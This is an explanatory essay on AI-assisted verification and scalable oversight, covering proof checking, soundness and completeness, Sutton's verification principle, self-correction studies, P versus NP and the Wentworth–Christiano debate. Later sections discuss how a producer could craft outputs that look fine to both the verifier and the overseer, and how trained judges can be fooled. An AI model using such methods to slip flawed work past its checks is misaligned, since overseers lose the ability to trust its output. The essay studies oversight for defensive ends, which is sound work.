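# AI-assisted verification: overseeing AI by checking solutions one could not have produced

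## What it means to check work one could not have done

AI-assisted verification means using other AI systems, or exact tools such as proof checkers, to check an AI system's output, so that a person can decide whether to rely on work they could not have done. AI systems now write proofs, programs and research reports faster than people can read them, and some of the results are beyond what most readers could judge. The method is appealing because checking a solution often takes much less skill and effort than finding one. It is less settled how often this is true, and how much it helps a person overseeing a very capable system.

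In April 2026, Liam Price had a proof he could not have produced himself. Price was 23 and had not yet been to university, according to Nature. He had given ChatGPT an old problem of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and the model, GPT-5.4 Pro, returned a proof after a single prompt. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Erdős gave each such set a score and guessed that the highest possible score drops to exactly one as the numbers in the set get larger. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, prominent mathematicians had tried to prove this and got stuck. Price did not know that history, and he could say only that the output "looked like a right solution".

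The model's own confidence gives someone like Price little reason to believe the proof, and asking the model to look again may not add much. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites work from 2024 that found no reliable demonstration of models correcting themselves on general tasks from their own feedback alone. Price sent the proof to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, who alerted specialists. One of them, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford, had worked on the problem and called the raw text "quite poor". An expert had to sift through it to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, then shortened the proof and brought out its main idea.

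So Price's grounds came from people who could follow the argument. There are few such people, and their number does not grow with the number of proofs. Proofs multiplied quickly in a year when, as Quanta Magazine reported, an AI model produced its first historically significant one. Programmers have a similar problem for a different reason. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. An engineer at one of these companies could perhaps have written any given piece of that code, but nobody there could read all of it.

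Researchers disagree about what a person needs in order to accept an AI's work. Zhang and colleagues argue that a user can have good grounds for accepting a claim after checking its consequences or the argument for it, without seeing the model's internals, which they call verifiability without transparency. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless", and they propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to an independent examiner without AI help. The two demands are compatible up to a point. Engineers are entitled to use theorems whose proofs they have never read, because someone competent checked the proofs. But an organisation in which nobody understands the work will struggle to decide what the checks should test. Both groups want more than an output that looks right, and so did the computer scientist Richard Sutton,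 whose principle holds that an AI system can maintain knowledge only as far as it can verify that knowledge itself.

### Scalable oversight

The wider research problem is called scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems reliably on tasks too hard or too costly for a person to judge unaided. Tasks that are too hard pose a different problem from tasks that are too costly.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. Its example is a group of people with no medical training who try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting a clinician or a textbook. The model was trained on more medical research than any single clinician has read, but also on a great deal of debunked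 research and uninformed social media posts, and the group must get it to draw on the reliable material.

Work can also be impractical to check because of its length. A lawyer could judge every passage of a long contract, but Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) observe in *How to Avoid Debate* that paying someone to read it all carefully, just to produce one item of training data, would be unreasonably expensive. Bodkin and colleagues think human oversight will become too expensive well before the work becomes too difficult to check, because the volume of AI output is already straining reviewers who could understand it if they had the time. Maja Trębacz of OpenAI has the same worry about code. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, she describes the aim as making sure that people's ability to verify code grows as quickly as AI's ability to produce it.

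Whether anyone yet practises scalable oversight depends on how broadly one defines the term. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading lab has used the research protocols, such as staged debates between models, in production. But OpenAI runs an AI reviewer on every code change its engineers propose, which Trębacz presents as scalable oversight in practice.

### Checking in training and checking in use

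An AI system's work is checked at two stages, one of which is training, particularly reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for each attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

When a check's verdict serves as the reward in training, the quality of the check limits what the model can learn. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about training on human ratings, which it describes as fundamentally limited by people's capacity to evaluate a model's output correctly. If the check regularly gives high marks to one kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind of answer more common.

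The other place is use, where someone must accept or reject a single answer. Price had to do this, as does an engineer deciding whether to merge a change into a company's code.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the same checker should not serve both training and deployment. In training, OpenAI wants automated checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, and it tolerates false alarms. In deployment, an engineer has to deal with every alarm. The reviewer should therefore report a suspected bug only if the expected saving from a true report exceeds the effort of looking into it plus the expected damage from a false one. Suppose that catching a real bug early saves an hour, looking into a report takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. Then a report is worth making only if it has a better than 31% chance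 of being right. OpenAI accepted that its deployed reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for reports that engineers would bother to read, because it believed that people bypass a noisy tool altogether.

The tool's makers tuned it to leave out uncertain findings, so an engineer who treats a clean review as a guarantee may miss errors. Trębacz and colleagues themselves call over-reliance a serious risk.

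### Two errors and two virtues

AI-assisted verification involves three roles. The **producer** is the AI system whose output is being checked; writers on proof systems call it the prover. The **verifier** is the person, program, trained model or combination of these that checks the output. The **overseer** is the person or institution that must decide whether to rely on it. In Price's case, GPT-5.4 Pro was the producer, Lichtman and Tao were among the verifiers, and anyone who now wants to build on the theorem is an overseer. One person can be both verifier and overseer, but the roles are separate when someone relies on a check that someone else did.

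A verifier makes a **false acceptance** when it passes a wrong output and a **false rejection** when it fails a correct one. The terms for the properties that limit these errors come from the theory of interactive proofs, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s to study how a weak verifier can question a powerful prover that it has no reason to trust. **Soundness**, which limits false acceptances, means that the verifier rejects wrong claims except with a small known probability. **Completeness**, which limits false rejections, means that it accepts correct claims when the prover defends them honestly.

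In a Sudoku puzzle, for example, the solver must complete a nine-by-nine grid, with some digits already printed, so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains the digits 1 to 9 once each. A hard puzzle can take an hour of deduction and guessing to solve, but checking a filled grid takes a few minutes and no talent. The checker reads 27 groups (nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes) and then compares the grid with the printed puzzle. Without that comparison, which is easy to forget, a producer could hand in the finished grid from a different puzzle and pass all 27 tests. The **specification**, the precise statement of what an output must satisfy, therefore has to include the printed digits. The mathematician Bonato (2018) used Sudoku to introduce the P versus NP question, which asks, roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

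Someone who reads all 27 groups and makes the comparison will, barring slips, commit neither error. A hurried checker might make the comparison but read only one group, chosen at random. A correct grid still always passes, so completeness is perfect. A wrong grid has at least one bad group, so the hurried checker has at least a 1 in 27 chance of catching it. That is poor soundness, but the bound is known and holds however cleverly someone constructed the grid. Zhang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an organiser who reviews an AI-written conference schedule against fixed records. If the schedule must meet J requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model replies.

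Soundness and completeness are each of little use alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound and one that accepts everything is perfectly complete. Zhang and colleagues therefore set a target for each. A review should accept a false claim with probability at most δ, and a true claim, honestly defended, with probability at least 1 − γ. If δ is 0.01 and γ is 0.1, the review would accept on average no more than about 10 of every 1,000 false claims and at least 900 of every 1,000 true ones. The soundness target has to hold against any producer, including one trying to deceive, while the completeness target requires only that an honest producer can succeed.

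The classical theory assumes a verifier that performs every check perfectly. Zhang and colleagues include human mistakes in their model. For example, a tired checker who reads a 6 as an 8 will reject a correct grid. AI verifiers also accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study in which one language model questions another, links both kinds of error to a verifier working near the limit of its competence in a subject.

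### Four kinds of check

Few outputs are as easy to check as a completed Sudoku grid. The available verification methods fall into four broad kinds, and each requires the overseer to trust something.

| Kind of check | How it works | What the overseer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | A program applies fixed rules to the output, as a proof checker or a test suite does | The checking program, and the match between the specification and what the overseer meant |
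| Trained verifier | A model trained to grade outputs gives this one a score | The model's accuracy on outputs of this kind, including outputs shaped to please it |
| AI-assisted human judgment | A model points out possible flaws and a person decides | The person's ability to tell a real flaw from an invented one, and to notice what the model left out |
| Questioning the producer | A verifier puts questions to the producer, or two models argue opposite sides | That a false claim will probably break down under the questions |

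When a check is exact, the user still has to trust the specification. A proof assistant can confirm a formal theorem beyond reasonable doubt, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the theorem may not match the informal claim the user cared about. A trained verifier is harder to trust, because its developers usually judge it by its average performance, and a good average can hide systematic faults. Zhang and colleagues cite findings that language models acting as judges favour answers for their position, for their length, or because the judge wrote them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a survey of research priorities, lists as a core gap that nobody has verified the overseeing AI systems themselves.

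Keeping a person in charge does not remove the problem. In one fact-checking experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, explanations from a language model made people faster but also led them to accept convincing but wrong answers. Debate between two models is meant to guard against this by giving each a reason to expose the other's errors. According to Chen and colleagues, this requires both models to have the right incentives and equal abilities, and one of them to be truthful. The last condition rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may be true only in some settings.

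In practice, people combine these kinds of checking. OpenAI's code reviewer is a trained model that can run the code it examines, and an engineer decides what to do about its findings.

### The answer, the reasoning and the system

A check can target an answer or the reasoning behind it. Someone checking the filled grid need not know how the solver reached it. "The conjecture is true" is also an answer, but nobody can check it just by looking at that sentence, so the checker has to examine the proof, which is all Price had to offer. A program can be checked either way, by running a test suite to see what it does or by reading the code to see how it does it.

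Judging an answer correctly and judging the reasoning correctly are different skills. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long solutions to hard questions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with expert notes on where the flawed ones go wrong. Recchia and colleagues scored AI models on whether they could tell a flawed solution from a correct one and whether they named the same error as the expert. One part of the collection consists entirely of arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify what is wrong with it. A verifier that does this is right by luck, and Recchia and colleagues see less reason to expect its success to carry over to new problems.

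Checking reasoning can also help in training. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites evidence from mathematics that supervising each step can work better than supervising only the outcome. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this suits problems whose steps can each be checked against an answer, which is often not possible in open-ended work.

A model's explanation does not necessarily describe how the model reached its answer, so checking the reasoning means judging whether the written argument supports the claim. This check does not reveal the model's motives.

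Checking the system that gave an answer is separate from checking the answer. Developers attack their own models to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming), study the models' internal workings (interpretability), and measure accuracy over many questions. But Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) point out in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* that average accuracy gives no guarantee about any particular input. A model that has solved 99 problems out of 100 will probably solve the next one, but the overseer cannot tell from its record whether the next one is an exception.

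The kind of AI-assisted verification that matters for Price or the engineer checks answers and reasoning. Whether a proof is correct does not depend on who or what wrote it, and a correct proof gives no assurance that its author is safe to put in charge of anything. Being able to check a proof without trusting its author is useful at present, because the *Singapore Consensus* judges that current formal methods cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced systems will behave.

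## Why knowledge is said to depend on verification

In November 2001 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, wrote a short essay on what was wrong with AI research, *Verification, The Key to AI*. AI programs of the time held a good deal of knowledge, but programmers had typed in most of it and had to notice and fix any errors. Sutton (2001) proposed the Verification Principle, under which an AI system can create and maintain knowledge only as far as it can verify that knowledge itself. The principle bears on both how AI systems improve and when people can trust them, but those two questions need different arguments.

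### Chess, backgammon and birds with wings

Sutton's example of partial success is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue chose its own moves by searching through huge numbers of continuations and scoring each possible move by where it led. But it could not search to the end of the game, so it had to stop somewhere and estimate how good the position was, using a scoring function that people had tuned and that the program never tested. TD-Gammon, a champion backgammon program, improved its own scoring function by playing against itself. It compared its estimate for each position with its estimate a move later, and finally with the result of the game, and adjusted the function to shrink the difference.

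Programmers still had to enter the rules of both games. That is easy for chess, but Sutton points out that the results of most actions outside games are uncertain. For example, someone driving to work can't be sure how long it will take. Hand-built knowledge bases are the worst case. The best known is CYC, a long-running project to write common-sense knowledge down as formal statements. A database like this can contain the statement that birds have wings, but it cannot check whether they do.

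In a note dated a day before the essay, Sutton (2001) adds that writing knowledge down is easy compared with verifying it. Telling a robot that it can reach the lunchroom by going down one floor takes a single line. To verify this, the robot has to find the stairs, deal with closed doors and recognise the lunchroom, and it needs a separate test of whether it has arrived. Sutton thought that robots of the time usually lacked such a test. A robot might label something a doorway, fail to get through it, and keep labelling similar things as doorways until a person corrected it. Sutton's remedy was to tie each label to a result the robot could measure. For example, a robot that can try to sit down can correct its own idea of a chair by checking whether it succeeds.

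### The argument, premise by premise

Sutton does not set the argument out formally, but it goes roughly like this:

1. A large store of knowledge contains errors, and it acquires more as the world changes.
2. The store stays reliable only if something finds the errors and corrects them.
3. Either the system finds them or people do.
4. People can find errors only in what they are able to monitor and understand.
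5. So if the job falls to people, a reliable store cannot outgrow what people can monitor.

The argument supports the principle only for stores of knowledge too large for people to check. A database of fifty facts can be reliable if a librarian checks it every week, even though the database itself verifies nothing.

The first premise has held up well, even for systems that learn from text instead of from programmers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a language model fitted to error-free text should still be expected to produce errors. The proof uses the model as a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's rate of false statements is at least about twice this classifier's error rate on an even mix of true and false statements. Classification is hardest for facts that follow no pattern,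 such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a newly trained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything avoids such errors, so the premise applies only to a store that gives definite answers to many questions.

New information does not necessarily push out old errors when no one is looking for them, which supports the second premise. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and then retrained them on a different answer. When asked for the cure, the models gave the new answer. But when asked whether the old cure was correct, they still tended to say yes, as they did for the new one. The retraining never stated that the old answer was false, and real news often omits this too.

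The third premise leaves out most of what people know, which they learned from others. Many people know the distance to the Moon, for example, but hardly anyone has measured it. Philosophers call this knowledge by testimony, and they disagree about what justifies it. In the tradition of David Hume, a listener needs evidence that speakers of this kind are usually right, while in that of Thomas Reid, a listener may believe what people say unless there is some reason for doubt. On either view, somebody did measure the distance, so testimony still depends on someone having checked. But the one who knows need not be the one who verified, so the word "itself" in Sutton's principle is stronger than the argument requires. A separate proof checker or a second AI system might serve, as long as its capacity to check can grow with the store.

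Sutton supports the fourth premise with the maxim "Never program anything bigger than your head". This is good advice for one person but less compelling for many people with tools. No editor has read all of Wikipedia, and large companies run software that no single engineer understands. There must still be some limit to what people can check, and scalable oversight is largely an attempt to raise it.

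A system can also have a check that shares its mistakes. If Deep Blue's scoring function had overrated some kind of position, a deeper search would have found more ways of reaching such positions and confirmed the wrong moves. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI programmers. A critique from a second call to a model is one more inference from the same material, not outside evidence, unless it adds a new observation such as a test result. Suppose a system makes 100 errors and its checker catches 80% of them, leaving 20. If half of the errors come from a false belief that the checker shares, it misses those 50 and still catches 80% of the other 50, leaving 60.

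### The verifier's law

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), turned the importance of verification into a forecast about training. Under Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will end up solving every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The reasoning is that a reliable way of scoring attempts is all that reinforcement learning needs to get started. Wei lists five conditions that make a task verifiable in this sense:

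1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. The verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are.

Wei's main example is Google's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for further proposals. It works on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons with sides of length one. A computer can quickly check that the eleven fit without overlapping and rank the solutions by the size of the outer hexagon. Nobody needs the method to work on any other problem, so tailoring it to this one is not the fault it would usually be in machine learning.

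Wei adds that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. Some tasks still take longer to check than to do. Anyone can propose a new diet in a minute, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives a similar account in *Verifiability*, drawing on the history of computing. In the 1980s, computers took over tasks that someone could specify step by step, such as bookkeeping. Neural networks take over tasks whose results someone can verify, because a network can practise them. To practise, the network must be able to start again after each attempt and make many attempts, and an automatic process must reward the good ones.

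Neither Wei nor Karpathy requires the system to verify its own work. People wrote the program that measures the hexagons, and the law requires only that the program exist. By 2026 Sutton's account also allowed for verification from outside the system. In a speech covered in The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton described discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, and argued that ordinary generative AI lacks evaluation. Such a model may produce something new and valuable, but the novelty is lost if its value goes unrecognized. Evaluation can come from a person choosing the best of several images, or from a checkmate, a formally valid proof or a program that runs. Sutton therefore exempts systems with a built-in check from this criticism, and credits AlphaProof (which writes formal proofs) and Claude Code (which writes software)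 with true discovery.

Wei forecasts that within "the next few years" AI should solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions. The law also implies that progress will be uneven, with mathematics and programming well ahead of work that is hard to grade. Consistent with this, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, mostly on measures of programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Wei also cites as evidence for the law that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weak because researchers rarely build a benchmark for work they cannot grade, so most solved benchmarks would be easy to verify even if the law were false.

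It would count against the law if a problem met all five conditions, was known to have a solution, and still resisted years of serious effort. So would progress on work that nobody can grade automatically, if it were as fast as progress on work that can be graded that way. The second test is hard to apply because whether a task looks gradable depends partly on the models attempting it. In *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a researcher asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce a published AI safety experiment and scored each attempt against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, though the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The 2023 attempts were so poor that checking them would have revealed little difference between them, and the task would have looked unverifiable. This is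 only one task, and it did turn out to be gradable, but a fair test of the law would have to rate tasks for verifiability before anyone sees how models do on them.

### What happened when models checked themselves

The most direct way to have a language model verify its own answer is to ask it to review that answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models of the time by asking a question, asking the model to review its answer, and then asking the question again with the review attached. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one. The models could not distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, and when asked to look for problems, they changed many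 right answers to wrong ones.

Earlier researchers had reported gains from self-correction, but some of them had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's score on the mathematics problems rose to 97.5%. This method has little practical use because it requires already having the correct answers.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's checking of its own answers with checking by an exact program. They used four kinds of puzzle, with 100 of each. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, the player plans how to restack some blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with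 the words disguised. The figures are the percentages of puzzles solved.

| Puzzle | GPT-4, one attempt | GPT-4 checking itself | Exact checker replying only "right" or "wrong" | Exact checker, up to 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

Graph colouring is much easier to check than to solve, since the checker only has to compare the colours at the two ends of every link. Yet when Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a checker, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. It accepted only 25 of 382 wrong ones, so its soundness was fair but its completeness was terrible. A check that is easy in principle can still be too hard for a particular verifier. The last column of the table covers runs in which GPT-4 received no feedback and simply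 tried again. These runs show that most of the benefit came from having a reliable check to pick out the good attempts.

Newer models are better at correcting themselves, though not on every task. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the reasoning of open models and found that the models often corrected them as they went on. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave newer models the same plain request to look again. On logic puzzles in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, a second look removed about 66% of the errors on average and spoiled at most 2.1% of answers. On broader reasoning tests it spoiled up to 13.25%, and two of the five models did slightly worse overall on one set of multiple-choice questions.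 Within one benchmark, a second look helped more on the more verifiable tasks (correlation 0.65), although other AI models had rated how verifiable the tasks were.

Training a model to check its work has a larger effect than asking it to. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models either to solve mathematics problems or to judge their own solutions, then had each model judge solutions from a different model. Training the smallest model to judge raised its accuracy from 45.6% to 62.3%, while training it to solve problems raised it only to 46.0%. The largest model judged about equally well after either kind of training (68.8% and 69.5%). The models trained only to judge also became about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them. In every case, the training signal came from a program that compared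 answers with known solutions, so the models learned to check themselves from an external check.

### Improving a system and trusting it

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, tested whether verification makes a system better by measuring how much a model can improve using only its own judgement. They drew 128 answers to each problem, had the model score them, and compared the accuracy of the highly rated answers with that of all the answers. The difference is roughly how much the model could gain by training on the answers it selected. The smallest models gained nothing, because their scores carried no useful information. Larger models gained at first, but the difference fell to zero within a few rounds.

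An overseer must also be able to tell whether an answer has really been checked. Suppose two systems label every answer "verified", but one runs a rigorous check first and the other adds the label automatically. The first may be far more accurate, but the overseer sees the same label from both. The first system's check gives the overseer no reason to believe an answer until the overseer can check the verifier, perhaps by reading its code, running it again or trying it on cases with known answers.

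People or programs can also verify the work of a system that cannot verify itself. GPT-4 would have rejected nearly all its correct colourings, but the exact checker accepted them. The specialists who accepted Liam Price's proof did not need GPT-5.4 Pro to assess it.

If Sutton's programme succeeds, overseeing AI becomes harder. Sutton wanted an AI system to maintain its own representations, "perhaps different from those of others", instead of relying on people to do so. Its knowledge could then grow beyond what people can monitor, as Sutton intended, and nobody could check it item by item. Anthropic is already handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, according to its essay *When AI builds itself*. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), the company's Jack Clark argued that organisations, and eventually societies, need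 tools to verify that such systems' work is correct and matches human intent.

Checking a verifier can take far less work than checking everything it passes. The graph-colouring checker that Stechly and colleagues used is a single loop that compares the two ends of each link. Someone who has read those few lines can use the program on any number of colourings from any source, but nobody can read a trained model in that way.

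## Deciding whether an output is easier to check than to produce

Checking an AI's output is worthwhile only if it takes less effort than getting the answer some other way. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argues that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many fields, including computer science, where the claim has an exact meaning. A spectator can tell who won a match without being able to play at that level, and a shopper can choose a smartphone without knowing how to build one. A programmer can confirm a bug much more easily when shown the faulty line and the input that triggers it. Leike grants some exceptions, such as encryption, where scrambling a message is easier than breaking the code, but expects the rule to hold for academic research.

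### Certificates and NP

Suppose a courier has a road map of 20 towns and wants a round trip that passes through each town exactly once, which mathematicians call a Hamiltonian cycle. Someone who has found one can prove it exists by listing the towns in order. The courier checks that all 20 names appear exactly once, then looks up 20 roads on the map to confirm that each town connects to the next and the last to the first. Finding the route could be much harder, since there are about 61 quadrillion possible round trips.

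The list of towns is a certificate, and NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have certificates like this. More exactly, a question is in NP if there is a checking program and a polynomial p (a formula such as n² or n³) that meet three conditions. For a question of length n, the program finishes within p(n) steps. If the answer is yes, the program accepts at least one certificate no longer than p(n). If the answer is no, the program rejects every certificate.

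P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Everything in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer itself. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same.

The definition covers only "yes" answers. If the map allows no round trip, nobody knows how to prove this in every case with something as short as a list of towns. Similarly, a single input that crashes a program proves that it has a bug, but proving that it has none usually takes far more work.

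A proof that P and NP differ would mean that no program solves every case of the courier's problem in polynomial time, but the cases couriers meet might still be easy. An overseer could not learn from the proof whether a particular AI output comes with a certificate, or whether the available verifier is good enough to check it. GPT-4, for instance, was not good enough at checking graph colourings. A proof that P equals NP would not make checking pointless either. If solving a problem took n¹⁰ steps and checking a solution took n², checking would still be much faster.

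### What AI proved about hard problems in 2026

P versus NP was still unsolved on 28 November 2026, according to *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026). The same day, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported rumours of unpublished AI results, but nobody can check a result from a rumour alone.

AI has settled a related question, the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions. Each condition names three variables and a value for each, and it is met if at least one of the three has its named value. The question is whether some setting of the variables meets every condition. A program that always answered this in polynomial time would lead to a polynomial-time program for every problem in NP.

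Trying every setting of n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a method from 1985 that needs roughly 1.62ⁿ steps, still about 10²¹ for 100 variables. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which is that no method could lower the 1.62 below some fixed number greater than 1.

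In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-written proof that the hypothesis is false, announcing it in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic then released its own proof. Lance Fortnow gives the details in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, OpenAI's algorithm takes 2 to the power of n × log log n ÷ √(log n) steps for n variables. The exponent eventually drops below any fixed fraction of n, but very slowly. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the algorithm would be no faster at 65,536 variables than trying every setting, and at 18 quintillion variables the exponent would still be three-quarters of n.

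Fortnow adds that the algorithm offers no improvement for some other well-known problems in NP. The best methods for finding a travelling salesman's shortest round trip through n towns still take about 2ⁿ steps.

A month later, AI systems from Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This is a counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication, and researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for the main problem since the late 1970s. The result fits P ≠ NP but does not prove it, so the claim that some answers are far easier to check than to find is still a conjecture, though most computer scientists believe it.

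A language model can show the same difference. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to tell Hamiltonian cycles from other orderings of the same points. On graphs it had not seen, the model scored the true cycle above the false one 99.3% of the time, but it produced no correct cycles when asked to generate them.

The score was a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability of writing the answer to its probability before training. Razin and colleagues prove that such a model can score every right answer above every wrong one by a margin δ while its chance of writing a right answer grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If that factor is 10 and the model starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct cycle, it can learn to rank every correct cycle above every incorrect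 one and still have at most a one-in-100-million chance of writing a correct one.

### The halting objection

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that NP is the wrong evidence because computer scientists define it to include only problems whose solutions are easy to check. It therefore cannot show that solutions in general are easy to check. His counterexample is programs that halt, meaning that they finish instead of running forever. It is trivial to write one, such as a single line that prints "hello", but no program can correctly determine for every possible program whether it halts.

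The proof goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose some program H could correctly predict whether any program will halt. Then someone could write a program D that uses H to predict whether D itself will halt. D runs forever if H predicts that it will halt, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. Either way, H is wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

It can be hard to tell whether even a short program will ever halt. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It would halt only if Goldbach's conjecture, unproven since 1742, is false.

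But someone who delegates work rarely has to judge every possible program. An overseer who wants a program that halts can reject any that is hard to understand and ask for another, or require a proof that it halts. A cooperative producer can easily comply, because a program without loops or recursion obviously halts. Wentworth's comparison is also uneven, because it sets producing one program against judging all of them.

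Producers often know something that would make their work easier to check. For example, a producer can multiply 83 by 97 and present 8,051 as the product of two primes. A checker who sees only 8,051 has to search for the factors, and the search gets much longer as the numbers grow. If the producer also provides 83 and 97, the checker only has to multiply them and run a quick test that both are prime.

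An overseer who accepts only work that is easy to check will reject some correct work. For some tasks, there may be no easily checked version to ask for.

It also works less well against a producer that is trying to get something past the overseer. A checker has to understand whatever methods the producer used, whereas someone writing the program themselves can stick to methods they know. Wentworth worries about a producer that searches for outputs that look fine to both the verifier and the overseer, which leaves the overseer no reason to send the work back. People can do this too. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers competed to write harmful code that looked innocent.

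Defenders of delegation answer that a second AI can look for the hidden fault, and that confirming a fault is much easier than finding it, as Leike says of bugs. This works for each fault the second AI reports. But the overseer wants to know that no serious fault is left, and there may be no short proof of that, just as the courier may have no short proof that a round trip is impossible. Wentworth adds that people would mostly fail to notice faults that nobody can confirm, so the lack of known examples is only weak evidence that such faults are rare.

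### Can people judge what they delegate?

The halting example is part of a wider disagreement between Wentworth and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) traces most of their known differences about AI to whether solutions are generally easy to verify. Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano thinks they are, though Christiano might put it differently.

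Wentworth uses ordinary household goods as evidence, including a keyboard, a water bottle, a carpet and a refrigerator. He expects that thorough research into any one of them would usually turn up a defect that makes the owner's life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't know to look for the defect, so the manufacturer has no reason to fix it. Wentworth expects work delegated to AI to go wrong in the same way. He attributes to Christiano the view that such defects are exceptions and that delegation basically works, even when each assistant passes parts of its task to further assistants.

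Critics reply that people can tell that a bottle holds water, or that a chair takes their weight, without being able to make either. One commenter on Wentworth's post notes that enough research would reveal possible improvements to almost anything, so the claim means little until someone says how much research. The same commenter mostly finds good points when looking into popular products. Wentworth answers that the properties people can easily check rarely include all the ones that matter. For example, a chair and desk can seem comfortable but cause a sore neck hours later, and the owner may never work out why.

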